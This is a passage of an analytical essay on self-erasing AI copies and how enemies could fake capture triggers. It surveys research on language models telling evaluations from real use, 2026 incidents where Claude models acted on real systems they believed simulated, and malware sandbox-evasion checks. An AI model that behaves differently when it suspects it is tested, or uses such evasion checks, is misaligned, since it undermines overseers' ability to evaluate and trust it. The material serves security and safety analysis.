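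An accidental false-alarm rate describes how often events that look like a capture happen by chance. When an enemy fakes a capture deliberately, the relevant figure is how often the mechanism reacts to a good imitation. If the imitation produces the same sensor readings as a real capture, the mechanism will react to both equally often. A mechanism that erases 95% of captured copies will also erase 95% of copies exposed to a perfect imitation, and improving it to erase 99% of captured copies will raise the rate for faked captures to 99% as well.

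Suppose the designers of the hypothetical force of 1,000 copies cut its accidental erasures from 365 a year to about four. That would greatly help the people who maintain the machines, but an enemy who could perfectly imitate the capture signal would still erase 95% of the copies they could reach, and could choose the day.

### One method for many copies

Identical copies have identical triggers, so an enemy who finds a way to set off one can probably set off the rest. Stolen weights are dangerous because of the same common-mode failure, but an enemy doesn't need the weights for this attack. Even a successful erasure may leave a captured copy's sensors, radio and wiring intact, and an enemy could study those parts to learn what sets off the trigger in copies still in the field.

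A physical sensor reacts only to what happens at its own machine. Even with a method that works on every copy, an enemy who wants to set off 1,000 sensors has to find 1,000 machines and get close enough to each one. Scattering the copies is meant to make that search difficult. But scattering gives no protection against a broadcast erase command, or against the silence after an enemy destroys the heartbeat transmitter, because both affect copies whose positions the enemy doesn't know.

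Anderson and Fuloria thought variety might limit how far an error or an attack could spread. Britain had six major energy suppliers and three makers of electricity meters, so there would be 18 systems to attack if each combination worked differently. They were slightly skeptical of having one standards body specify the controls for everyone. An owner who puts the same AI copy on the same hardware everywhere gives an enemy only one system to attack.

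Adding more safeguards inside each machine doesn't necessarily make it harder for an enemy to force a shutdown. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent "security blocks" in every AI chip, each able to prevent unauthorized use. A thief would have to get around every block without damaging the chip, which makes the chip very hard to run without permission. But if all the blocks depend on the same authorization message, an enemy can stop the chip by keeping that message from arriving.

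### Couldn't an enemy just destroy the machine?

A trigger that can be faked arguably gives an enemy no new power, because someone close enough to stage a break-in could usually destroy the machine with a hammer or a grenade. *Provably safe systems* acknowledges that an adversary who spends enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, so a secure system has to survive such losses anyway.

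The objection is largely right for a trigger that depends only on sensors inside one machine. The enemy still has to find the machine and approach it, and the owner loses one copy either way. But erasure may still suit the enemy better than an explosion. If the copy was controlling an armed vehicle, erasing it leaves the enemy with an intact vehicle and nothing on board to resist them.

Forced erasure is also harder to notice than a burned-out truck, which is plain evidence of an attack, because a copy that has erased itself looks like another false alarm. At the earlier accident rate of 0.1% a day, a force of 1,000 copies would lose an average of one a day. If the accidents are independent, three or more losses would occur on the same day about once every twelve days by chance. An enemy who wiped two extra copies a day could therefore hide among the accidents for a while, although after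 a month the owner would have lost about 90 copies instead of the usual 30.

The objection is much weaker for broadcast commands and heartbeats, because the enemy doesn't have to be near the copies. To destroy 1,000 scattered machines, the enemy would have to find each one and carry out at least 1,000 successful attacks. It could instead erase all the copies by taking over one command system or silencing one transmitter, although either may be very hard.

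An enemy who jams the radio link cuts the copies off from their owner. Copies without a self-erasure timer can keep working on their last orders, and the owner regains contact when the jamming stops. But if the copies have a timer that erases them after too long without a heartbeat, the enemy can wipe them permanently by jamming the link for long enough.

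## Can an AI copy judge for itself that it has been captured?

Letting an AI copy judge its surroundings and decide when to erase itself is attractive because the copy might notice a seizure that sets off no tamper sensor, for example if an enemy towed a closed vehicle into a hangar. Some malware already makes a simpler judgment of this kind when it checks whether it is running on a researcher's test machine.

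The difficulty is that the copy knows its surroundings only through its inputs, and an enemy may be supplying them.

### Fooling a captured copy and fooling a free one

Once captors hold a machine, they control everything the copy receives. To prevent erasure, they have to make captivity look like normal service. For a copy that analyzes documents on a server, they may only need to keep sending it documents. A copy that drives a vehicle is much harder to fool, because the camera images, motion readings and satellite navigation data have to agree with each other and respond to the copy's steering.

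Captors can also stop the copy from judging whether it has been captured by switching the machine off. A small battery can power a tamper sensor, but a large model needs hundreds of watts to run.

A genuine message from the owner doesn't prove that the copy is free, because captors can leave the antenna connected and the owner may not have noticed the capture. If the copy treats silence as proof of capture, it again depends on a heartbeat signal.

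An enemy who wants an uncaptured copy to erase itself controls fewer inputs but may not need many. Loudspeakers playing the enemy's language or a text message saying that the unit has surrendered might be enough.

Probability theory shows why more intelligence doesn't solve this. The odds that someone has captured the copy, given what it observes, are

P(captured | inputs) / P(free | inputs) = [P(captured) / P(free)] × [P(inputs | captured) / P(inputs | free)]

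In the hypothetical force of 1,000 copies that loses 100 a year to capture, the odds that a particular copy is captured on a given day are about 1 to 3,650. To conclude that capture is as likely as not, the copy would need evidence 3,650 times as probable if it had been captured as if it had not. If captors imitate normal service perfectly, everything the copy sees is equally probable in both cases, so even a perfect reasoner would leave the odds at 1 to 3,650.

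Foreign voices and uniforms would normally make that ratio very high. But if an enemy might stage them, a free copy is also more likely to encounter them, and the ratio falls. How far it falls depends on how often the enemy stages such scenes, which the copy has no good way of knowing.

### How well models tell a test from real use

No published study seems to measure how well AI models detect capture. The closest research is on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell when its developers are testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to identify the tests.

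They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent used tools to carry out a task.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*, using 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a test suite or from live service, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model had the best score, so later models may well do better.

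Some of their other findings are less encouraging for self-erasure. In a side experiment, six models judged transcripts of real coding work using only two questions, and they wrongly labeled the work a test in about half of their answers. The judgments varied noticeably with which AI model had produced the transcript, mostly because of its writing style. All the judges found transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. If style can shift the judgment this much by accident, an enemy could probably shift it on purpose.

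The wording of the question also affected the model's answer. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind tasks from GDPval, a test built from realistic professional work, it almost never identified them as a test. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually did. If a designer asked a copy to check whether it had been captured, its answer could also depend on the wording of the question.

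These studies also depend on the model answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), such probes distinguished tests from real use in every model examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports best-layer scores from about 0.60 to 0.86 for a range of open models small enough to fit on a drone. For many of those models, the average score across all layers was close to 0.5, which is chance, so a designer would need to know in advance which layer to probe.

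A model may also think of the possibility unprompted. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test. A designer wouldn't have to rely on this, because software could ask the copy every minute whether it had been captured.

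### Why capture is a harder problem

Tests often contain obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or contrived scenarios. Captors have a strong reason to remove every clue they can, and they can start from the copy's real work. The models in these studies also read transcripts from the outside, while a copy in the field would have to interpret images, sounds and sensor readings as they arrived, while doing another task.

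Real captures would also be much rarer than tests were in these studies. Li and colleagues used 413 test transcripts and 333 from real use, so a model that often raised false alarms could still get a respectable score. If the scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.89, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of tests would also flag about 46% of real use. A threshold that flagged only 0.1% of real use would catch about 9% of tests.

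The second threshold matches the invented force's accident rate if each copy makes one judgment a day. That rate produced more false erasures than true ones, and here the copies would also miss most captures. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, catching 95% of tests would mean flagging about 25% of real use, and holding false alarms to 0.1% would mean catching only about 22% of tests.

A copy could judge its situation many times and combine the results. This helps if the errors are independent, but a model that has misread its situation may keep misreading it.

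### Mistaken beliefs in the 2026 incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models acted on real systems that they mistook for part of the exercise. The tests were meant to run in a sealed simulation, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access.

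One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, did not recognize the organizations that vouched for the security certificates on its connections and took this as a sign that the internet was simulated, although the certificates were genuine. It also treated the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment.

The mistake about the date could matter for any copy that stays in the field for long. Anthropic didn't say what caused it, but a model's training data stops at some point, and later events can look invented to the model. A copy that had served through a year of war would have seen plenty of true but unfamiliar news. If its instructions told it to look for signs of a staged world, it might well mistake that news for them.

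In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and partly retracted its explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written. Its researchers had shown separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs from the original run, one at a time and without context, and those instances judged 79% to be from real systems. During the original run, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

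The model could recognize the evidence but misread it in context, so a designer might have fresh instances judge each piece separately. But a copy would need to recognize both real and simulated settings. The 79% comes from a run largely on the real internet, so it doesn't show how often a fresh instance would mistake a simulation for the real thing.

An internal research model used roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to investigate its surroundings. It found genuine certificates, but it also found that a well-known public storage site was missing and that some replies came back suspiciously fast. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed this stage, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

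If that model had been built to erase itself when it concluded that it was in a captor's replica, it would have erased itself while still in its owner's hands. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had told the model to expect a simulation, and believing it was in one let it carry on with its task. A copy in the field would expect real service, so the same tendency to carry on could make it miss a capture.

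Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that it had reached a real company's system, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked at various points in the run, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. A captured copy could make the same kind of mistake by correctly recognizing that the soldiers around it are foreign but taking them for allies.

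The models' judgments could also change when nothing in the outside world had changed. To save space, a summary sometimes replaced Mythos 5's working record. After the second time this happened, the share of its answers that acknowledged a possible effect on the real world rose from near zero to about 40%. A copy on a long mission might need the same kind of summary, and its view of whether it had been captured could depend on what the summary left out.

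In another experiment, researchers added a true line to a tool's output stating that a server was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then dropped its original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. An enemy could try adding a false line to text that a free copy would read, perhaps in a document or a radio message.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that in these incidents the model was accidentally given false information by its environment and believed it. The evidence about what the model believed is less clear. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that they were real. The tool can make things up, so Anthropic treated this as weak evidence.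 If the result is right, a copy's internal activity could point to capture while its written reasoning denied it.

The other major incident of July 2026 has less bearing on this question. OpenAI attributed its models' behavior in its technical report to impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. None of these causes depends on a model being wrong about where it is.

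If the decision is left to the copy, erasure also depends on its willingness to erase itself. In one of Anthropic's experiments, stronger evidence raised how often Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what it did.

### What a machine can prove to its owner

If the copy can't reliably tell who holds it, perhaps the owner can check from a distance. Remote attestation lets a machine prove what hardware and software it is running. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes an attester, here the machine, which makes claims that others can verify, and a relying party, here the owner, which decides whether to trust the attester.

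As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The owner sends a random number to make sure the reply is new. The hardware signs the number and the fingerprint with a protected key, and the owner checks the signature through a chain of certificates leading back to the manufacturer. If the fingerprint matches the approved software, the owner can send the key that unlocks the weights.

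*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines such checks with encryption. The main processor and the GPU each provide a signed report, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the checks succeed. The weights stay protected in memory and on the connections between chips, so even the host computer's operating system can't read them. If captors replaced the approved software with a program for stealing weights, the check would fail, and an owner who waited for the result before sending the key would withhold it.

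But captors who leave the software alone will pass. Suppose enemy troops storm a server room and keep the machines running. The chips, software and network address are unchanged, so the machines produce equally valid reports. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the established methods don't "speak to where the machine physically is", and proposes adding evidence of a machine's location on the network. That might reveal that someone had moved a machine to another country, but it wouldn't show who was in the server room.

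Attestation also relies on the manufacturer's keys staying secret. Anyone who extracted a signing key from a genuine chip could sign false reports, and captors with a laboratory are well placed to try. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, found that its complexity, proprietary design and lack of public specifications make it hard for outsiders to check thoroughly. The established methods also need data-center hardware, which a small drone may not carry.

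Even a flawless report goes from the machine to the owner, so the copy learns nothing from it about its captors. The owner could send back a signed reply to show the copy that the owner still trusts the machine. But that reply is just another heartbeat, and an owner who hasn't heard about an attack on the server room will keep sending it.

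## Has a false or stolen signal ever disabled a whole fleet?

Yes, this has happened, at least outside the military. In 2017 a researcher registered one web address and halted a worm that was spreading around the world. In March 2026 intruders reportedly wiped tens of thousands of a company's laptops and phones in three hours. Nobody has reported anything similar happening to a weapon or an AI copy.

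Much of the evidence comes from malware. Malware writers face a problem similar to that of someone designing a self-erasing weapon. Their programs run on scattered machines they don't control, and some of those machines belong to analysts who want to take the programs apart.

### Malware that looks for signs of a laboratory

An analyst who receives a suspicious program usually runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off system that records what the program does. The sandbox is often a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. For a malware author, having a program run in a sandbox amounts to capture, so many authors write their programs to check for signs of a sandbox and do nothing harmful if they find any.

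The checks are mostly simple. A program can use a Windows function to check whether a debugger, a tool for examining running code, is attached to it. It can check whether the maker of the network card is a virtualization vendor. It can also time an instruction that runs more slowly on a virtual machine, or check whether the mouse pointer ever moves.

*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) measured how common these checks are among 183,340 Windows programs, 9,871 of them harmless, using a tool that recognizes 53 publicly documented checks. Among malware that started properly, the share that ran at least one check rose from 32.0% for samples from 2016 to 40.4% for those from 2020. The share was 29.6% for malware from advanced groups that pick their targets, and 8.4% for harmless programs.

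These percentages count programs that run a check, and not all of those hold back when they find something. An older experiment that Maffia and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring how many do. In 2008 Chen and colleagues ran 6,900 malicious programs with and without analysis tools, and 40% behaved less maliciously with the tools present. Almost all of the effect came from debuggers, with 39% of the programs holding back when one was attached and only 4% doing so in a virtual machine.

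Maffia and colleagues also faked the trigger, but only to find out which checks were meant for evasion. They took 10,000 programs that used common checks and ran each one twice. For the debugger checks, one run included a false report that a debugger was attached, and the programs behaved differently between runs in 96% of cases. False reports of a nearly full disk or very little memory, which suggest a sandbox with few resources, changed behavior in 67% and 74% of cases. A single false report was therefore usually enough to change what the malware did, but the changes were not all shutdowns. The researchers counted any difference in visible actions, such as writing files or opening connections.

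The opposite deception worked too, with the tool hiding many signs of the laboratory, for example by reporting four processors instead of one and adjusting the clock. Almost every program that ran a check then carried on. In the 2020 group, 40.4% of the programs ran a check, and 40.3% ran one and stayed active. Only 50 basic requests to the operating system were needed to count as "active", but a prepared captor clearly had little trouble with the documented checks.

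The most common check in 2016 and 2017, which looked for the network card of a particular virtualization product, fell to eighth place in 2018 and had dropped out of the top twenty by 2020. Maffia and colleagues suggest that companies had moved their servers onto virtual machines, so the check was making malware avoid valuable victims, and these false alarms had come to outweigh its benefits. An armed force that treated lost radio contact as a sign of capture could face the same problem once jamming became routine. Malware authors could leave the check out of their next version, but the force would have to update copies that it might not be able to reach.

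### How one web address stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads between computers without anyone having to open a file. In May 2017 it encrypted the files on Windows machines and demanded a ransom. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that it had hit more than 200,000 victims in 150 countries within days.

Before doing any damage, each copy tried to contact a web address made of a long string of meaningless letters, and it quit if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address, so no copy got an answer until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered it for about ten dollars on 12 May. He wanted to track the infection and didn't know that registering the address would stop it.

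Hutchins thought the check was a badly designed test for a sandbox. Some sandboxes answer every request a program makes, so that it keeps running and reveals more. An answer from an address that doesn't exist would therefore indicate a sandbox. If he was right, registering the address made every copy that checked it respond as if it were in a sandbox, even on the ordinary internet.

Others thought the check was a deliberate off switch, which the worm's authors could use by registering the address themselves. If so, Hutchins unknowingly issued their stop command, and it worked because the worm had no way to check who had registered the address. The authors never explained the check. The fixed address fits an off switch slightly better, since a careful sandbox test would try a new random address each time, but a carelessly programmed sandbox test would explain it just as well.

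A single action affected every copy of that version that could reach the address, including copies on machines nobody had located. Nobody knows what share of the copies that was. Some computers could reach the web only through a company's proxy server, which the worm's request didn't use, so copies on those computers never received the answer. Other versions with different addresses appeared within days.

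The shutdown was also reversible. A copy that quit hadn't necessarily erased anything, so the protection lasted only as long as the address stayed online. Attackers tried to knock it offline by flooding it with traffic. The shutdown didn't restore files the worm had already encrypted.

If WannaCry had depended on a heartbeat from that address, a successful flood would have stopped the worm instead of reviving it.

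### Scarecrow: making every computer look like a laboratory

Hutchins exploited one worm's check by accident. A team at IBM built a program named Scarecrow to do something similar on purpose, against malware in general.

*Deactivating Evasive Malware* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2019), an IBM patent application, outlines the method. The defender installs software that makes an ordinary office computer imitate an analysis machine, so malware that checks for such machines withholds its attack. Security companies had spent years trying to make their analysis machines look like ordinary computers, and Scarecrow does the reverse.

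In tests on real evasive malware, Scarecrow deactivated 89.56% of the samples. It also stopped variants of well-known ransomware, including WannaCry and Locky. The most commonly used harmless software ran with little or no disturbance, probably because few ordinary programs behave differently on an analysis machine.

About one sample in ten carried on. Some of these may have relied on a sign that Scarecrow didn't imitate, or needed several signs at once. The 89.56% success rate covers only malware already known to be evasive. If Scarecrow did equally well against every program in Maffia and colleagues' 2020 group that ran a check, it would stop about 36% of the whole group (0.404 × 0.8956), because about 60% never checked for a laboratory.

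The 89.56% figure would also be misleading for a force of identical copies, because it is the share of different malware samples that the deception fooled. Copies of a single program that run the same check on the same false signs will normally all react the same way, so the deception would fool either nearly all of them or almost none.

Scarecrow's developers also tested it against the most advanced techniques of the time for distinguishing analysis machines from ordinary ones. Those techniques failed when both kinds of machine ran Scarecrow. If a program can't distinguish the two, its author can only let it run on both or on neither.

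A defender using Scarecrow owns the computer and can control almost everything the malware detects there. An enemy trying to trick an uncaptured AI copy would usually lack this advantage.

When a decoy makes a malware program quit, its author usually loses only one victim out of many, and the program may run again if someone removes the decoy. An AI copy that has erased its key can't recover that way.

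### How malware authors adapted

*Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, 2018), a survey that predates Scarecrow's published results, found that malware authors were gradually adopting methods that work without trying to identify the sandbox. One of these is stalling. A sandbox has many programs to get through and gives each one only a few minutes, so the malware waits before doing anything harmful. Scarecrow's false signs would not affect such a program, because it never looks for them.

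Others kept the check but changed what happens when the result is unclear. Joe Security, which sells malware sandboxes, described a loader (a program that installs other malware) that looks for values indicating real graphics hardware. If it finds none, it quits silently. But if the check fails, times out or returns something unexpected, the loader skips it and carries on. Joe Security calls the check an opportunistic filter rather than a hard requirement.

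The loader's design accepts more missed captures in exchange for fewer false alarms. That is an easy choice for a criminal, because even if an analyst captures a sample and learns how to block that version, the criminal can write another. The owner of an AI force has far more to lose from a missed capture.

### PlugX: the owner's own delete command

Police removed PlugX, malware for spying on Windows computers, by using the erase command it already contained, so they did not have to imitate capture.

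According to the Justice Department, the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop this version of PlugX. It spread through USB flash drives. Each infected computer contacted a single internet address written into the malware and waited for instructions.

By September 2023 the server at that address was no longer responding. Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay, researchers at the French security company Sekoia, took over the address for $7, as The Record reported. It then began to receive about 1,000 requests a second, according to *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024), the slides of a conference talk. Over six months the requests came from 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day. The hackers seemed to have abandoned the network, but Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who controlled the server's address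 or could intercept its traffic could send the infected machines any command.

PlugX encrypted its messages with a two-part key. One part was written into every copy of the malware, so anyone with a sample could read it, and whoever controlled the server supplied the other. The malware never checked for a digital signature, so it would accept commands from anyone who controlled the server's address, including the two researchers who had bought it for $7. A single reply containing the self-delete command was enough to remove PlugX from a computer, and the same reply worked on every infected computer.

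The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for one of the search warrants describes what the command does. PlugX first deletes its own files and the settings that launch it when the computer starts. It then writes a small temporary script and shuts itself down, because a running program often can't delete its own file. The script deletes the program, its folder and finally itself. The FBI tested the command beforehand and found that it did not affect the computer's legitimate files or functions.

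French authorities began removing PlugX on 18 July 2024 and shared the method with other countries through Europol, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*. In the United States, a court issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department put the American total at about 4,258 computers and networks. A separate count in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* lists 59,475 cleaning messages sent to 5,539 internet addresses across ten countries.

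The share of infected machines this represents is hard to estimate. The affidavit states that at least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but a computer can use many addresses over time or share one with other computers. The 9% obtained by dividing 4,258 by 45,000 is therefore a poor estimate.

The share probably reflects legal limits more than any resistance in the malware. Aimé and Meslay worried about the legality of deleting software from strangers' computers, so they offered each country's authorities the means to clean machines on its own networks. The FBI then limited itself to American computers, and each warrant gave it 14 days. A wartime enemy wouldn't seek a warrant and could have sent the reply to every machine that made contact.

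The operation was slow partly because each infected computer had to make contact before it could receive the command. A computer that was switched off or disconnected couldn't receive it until it came back online. Scattered AI copies that rarely made contact would be similarly protected from a stolen erase command, but not from a heartbeat trigger.

The deletion was permanent on each computer, but infected flash drives survived it and could reinfect the computer if someone plugged them in later. Aimé and Meslay developed a second method that also cleaned any drive attached at the time, but it required running their own code on the victim's machine and rearranging the files on the drive. The surviving drives acted as backups that the delete command couldn't reach. An AI force might have similar backups if its owner kept copies switched off in storage, where neither a command nor a missing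 heartbeat could affect them.

PlugX is weak evidence about a well-run military system, because its makers had lost control of the address that commanded it and had never used signatures. Even so, the Justice Department worried that they might respond, and asked the court to keep the operation secret because publicity would have given them a chance to alter the malware. An armed force would presumably be watching its own command system and react much faster. But the case shows that a working erase command, built for its owner's convenience, will work for anyone who can send it.

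### The mass wipe at Stryker

Stryker, a medical technology company based in Michigan, was using ordinary commercial software to manage its employees' computers and phones. Such software can usually erase a device remotely, so that a laptop thief can't read the company's files. This makes it the closest civilian counterpart to anti-capture self-erasure, although the erase command comes from an administrator rather than a sensor in the machine.

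On 11 March 2026, devices across Stryker began to wipe themselves. SecureWorld's *Iran-Linked Hacktivist Group Hits Stryker in Destructive Wiper Attack* cites several accounts from employees who said the wipes came through Microsoft Intune, a device-management service. The company told staff to remove its management software from their devices at once. Some employees had enrolled their own phones for work and lost their personal data too.

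KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that day that Stryker had sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States. Handala, a group the report linked to Iran's intelligence agencies, claimed responsibility. Handala's claim was still unconfirmed when Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) described the company's global operations as crippled.

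There is no official count of the wiped devices. SOCRadar, a security company, cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer, whose unnamed source said that nearly 80,000 devices were wiped between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC. According to MassDevice, the attackers claimed to have erased over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, but they had reason to exaggerate. *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026), published six days after the attack, puts the number in the tens of thousands. Outsiders have neither a reliable count nor the number of devices enrolled, so they can't calculate what share the company lost.

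How the attackers got in is also unconfirmed. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describes an attack on the company's internal Microsoft environment but doesn't name the management tool. Stryker said at first that it had found no malware. On 23 March it corrected this, saying the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, but that the file couldn't spread. SOCRadar considers it plausible that the attackers stole an administrator's access, perhaps through phishing, and used Intune to send the wipes, but it labels this an inference. Palo Alto Networks, the security firm that helped Stryker investigate, had warned that the group reportedly worked this way.

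If the inference is right, the attackers took over the command system, so signatures would not have stopped them. Anderson and Fuloria had feared this kind of attack on electricity meters 16 years earlier.

Stryker recovered in about a month. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and some patients had operations rescheduled because their custom-made implants arrived late. In an amended filing to the US securities regulator, which MassDevice dates to 9 April, Stryker (2026) said its manufacturing was fully operational and it had restored its ordering and distribution systems. The attack materially affected its first-quarter results, but the company expected no material effect on its full-year guidance. The devices were undamaged, so the loss was largely reversible, except for any data that existed nowhere else.

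The attack didn't reach Stryker's medical products. The company said many of them run separately from its internal network. Some are hosted by other cloud providers, and some use Linux, which this attack couldn't affect. An erase command, even a genuine one, works only within the system that carries it out. If Stryker had managed its hospital equipment through the same service as its laptops, the attackers might have been able to wipe that equipment too.

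An armed force could protect its command system better than a company protects its office network. It could keep the system off the internet, for instance, and it wouldn't enroll soldiers' private phones. But Stryker had advantages that a scattered force might lack. Its devices were in offices and homes, where people could reinstall the software or bring in a replacement, and the people doing the repairs weren't under fire. Employees who were warned in time could also remove the management software before the wipe reached their devices.

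## Why do nuclear missiles carry no destruct code?

The US military can destroy a test missile by radio if it flies off course. Its deployed nuclear missiles lack this feature, reportedly because an enemy might learn to send the command. This is the closest strategic precedent for a self-erasing AI force, because the military had to weigh the benefit of disabling its own weapons remotely against the risk that an enemy would do it.

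### Test missiles and missiles ready for war

Engineers fit test missiles with explosives and a radio receiver so a safety officer on the ground can blow up any that stray. Frankel's *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) mentions a test of the submarine-launched Trident II in which the officer was within seconds of destroying the missile. The Navy has since sought onboard equipment that would trigger the destruction of a stray test missile automatically, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*. Destroying a test missile by mistake wastes one missile, and nobody is trying to cause that mistake.

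A 1971 agreement committed the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any nuclear weapon launched by accident or without authority. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the US government had never deployed a way to do this to a missile in flight. That was still the case when Allen and Levin took up the subject again in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (2024).

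The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, which mentions an order given in March 1958, warned that future radars would sometimes report false targets, and that missiles launched on a false alarm could not be turned back. Bombers could be turned back. Under a procedure called Fail Safe, they flew toward their targets but turned around unless they received a further order to attack. An enemy could have stopped the attack by blocking that order, much as a jammer can set off a heartbeat trigger, but the bombers could then land, refuel and take off again.

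Engineers had to design missile safeguards to work before launch. In the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), a committee led by James Fletcher reviewed the new Minuteman missile and recommended keeping each one disabled until a separate enabling order arrived. This would also let commanders stop a salvo partway through if the first missiles had been launched by mistake. The committee also wanted the decoders at each silo to erase their codes as soon as anyone got inside critical equipment.

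That last recommendation is an early form of zeroization triggered by tampering. A false alarm would presumably have disabled one missile until technicians reloaded its codes, and an enemy would have had to break into the silo to cause one. A destruct command sent by radio could have reached many missiles at once.

Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that if a missile seemed about to launch by itself, security teams parked a truck on the silo's lid as a last resort. They hoped the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open.

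### What Strategic Air Command feared

According to *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept destruct mechanisms out of its operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. SAC controlled the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Schlosser quotes General Thomas Power, who led SAC from 1957 to 1964, as objecting that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create a "fail-disable potential", meaning that agents with the right knowledge could turn the weapon into a dud.

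Both statements entered the current debate through Allen and Levin, who don't give the date or occasion of Power's remark. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) includes some of the declassified records behind Schlosser's book, but not Power's statement. Frankel searched Air Force and contractors' archives and questioned former senior officials, but found no official study of destroying nuclear missiles after launch. The fear is a plausible motive, but this evidence doesn't show whether SAC ever estimated how likely such an attack was.

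SAC had other reasons to dislike a destruct code. The armed services had already opposed putting locks on nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders disliked the idea of destruct codes mainly because the extra equipment might make the weapons less reliable.

The Minuteman's unlock code suggests how SAC ranked these goals. According to Blair, the code was eight zeroes until 1977, and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch the missile. In reply, Blair cited a 1973 technical manual that gives all zeroes as the normal setting, and SAC's history of 1977, which describes new panels that needed a code from outside the launch center. He also wrote that SAC made the change so that one crew member could sleep on duty. If he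 is right, SAC left a safeguard ineffective for years, so its refusal of a destruct code is only weak evidence that nobody could have made one secure.

### Frankel's destruct code

Frankel proposed a system that would detect an unauthorized launch, report it to a control center, and let the people with authority over launches decide whether to destroy the missile. The center would then send a destruct code by satellite and inform the threatened country. Satellites that watch for the heat of Soviet launches could also detect American ones.

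The radio link would be slow and cheap. Frankel assumed a center sending 50 different codes of 32 bits each, with six repeats, over ten minutes, and silence for nine-tenths of the time. The receiver would have to handle

(50 × 32 × 6) / 60 = 160 bits per second

since ten minutes with nine-tenths silence leaves 60 seconds of transmission. He calculated that a satellite 36,000 kilometers above the Earth could cover a whole side of the planet with a 12-watt transmitter and a dish 40 centimeters wide.

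The code itself would be a random number stored in the missile, with a copy at the control center. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes of 32 bits. An enemy could try them all if the missile kept listening, so Frankel would have it accept only a few tries. With 100 tries, the chance of guessing one missile's code is

100 / 2^32 ≈ 1 in 43 million

If 400 missiles each had a different code and all received the same 100 guesses, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 107,000. Guessing might work badly even without a limit on tries. A receiver that handles 160 bits per second can take in only five codes a second, or about 9,000 during a half-hour flight, so the chance of destroying any given missile would be about 1 in 480,000.

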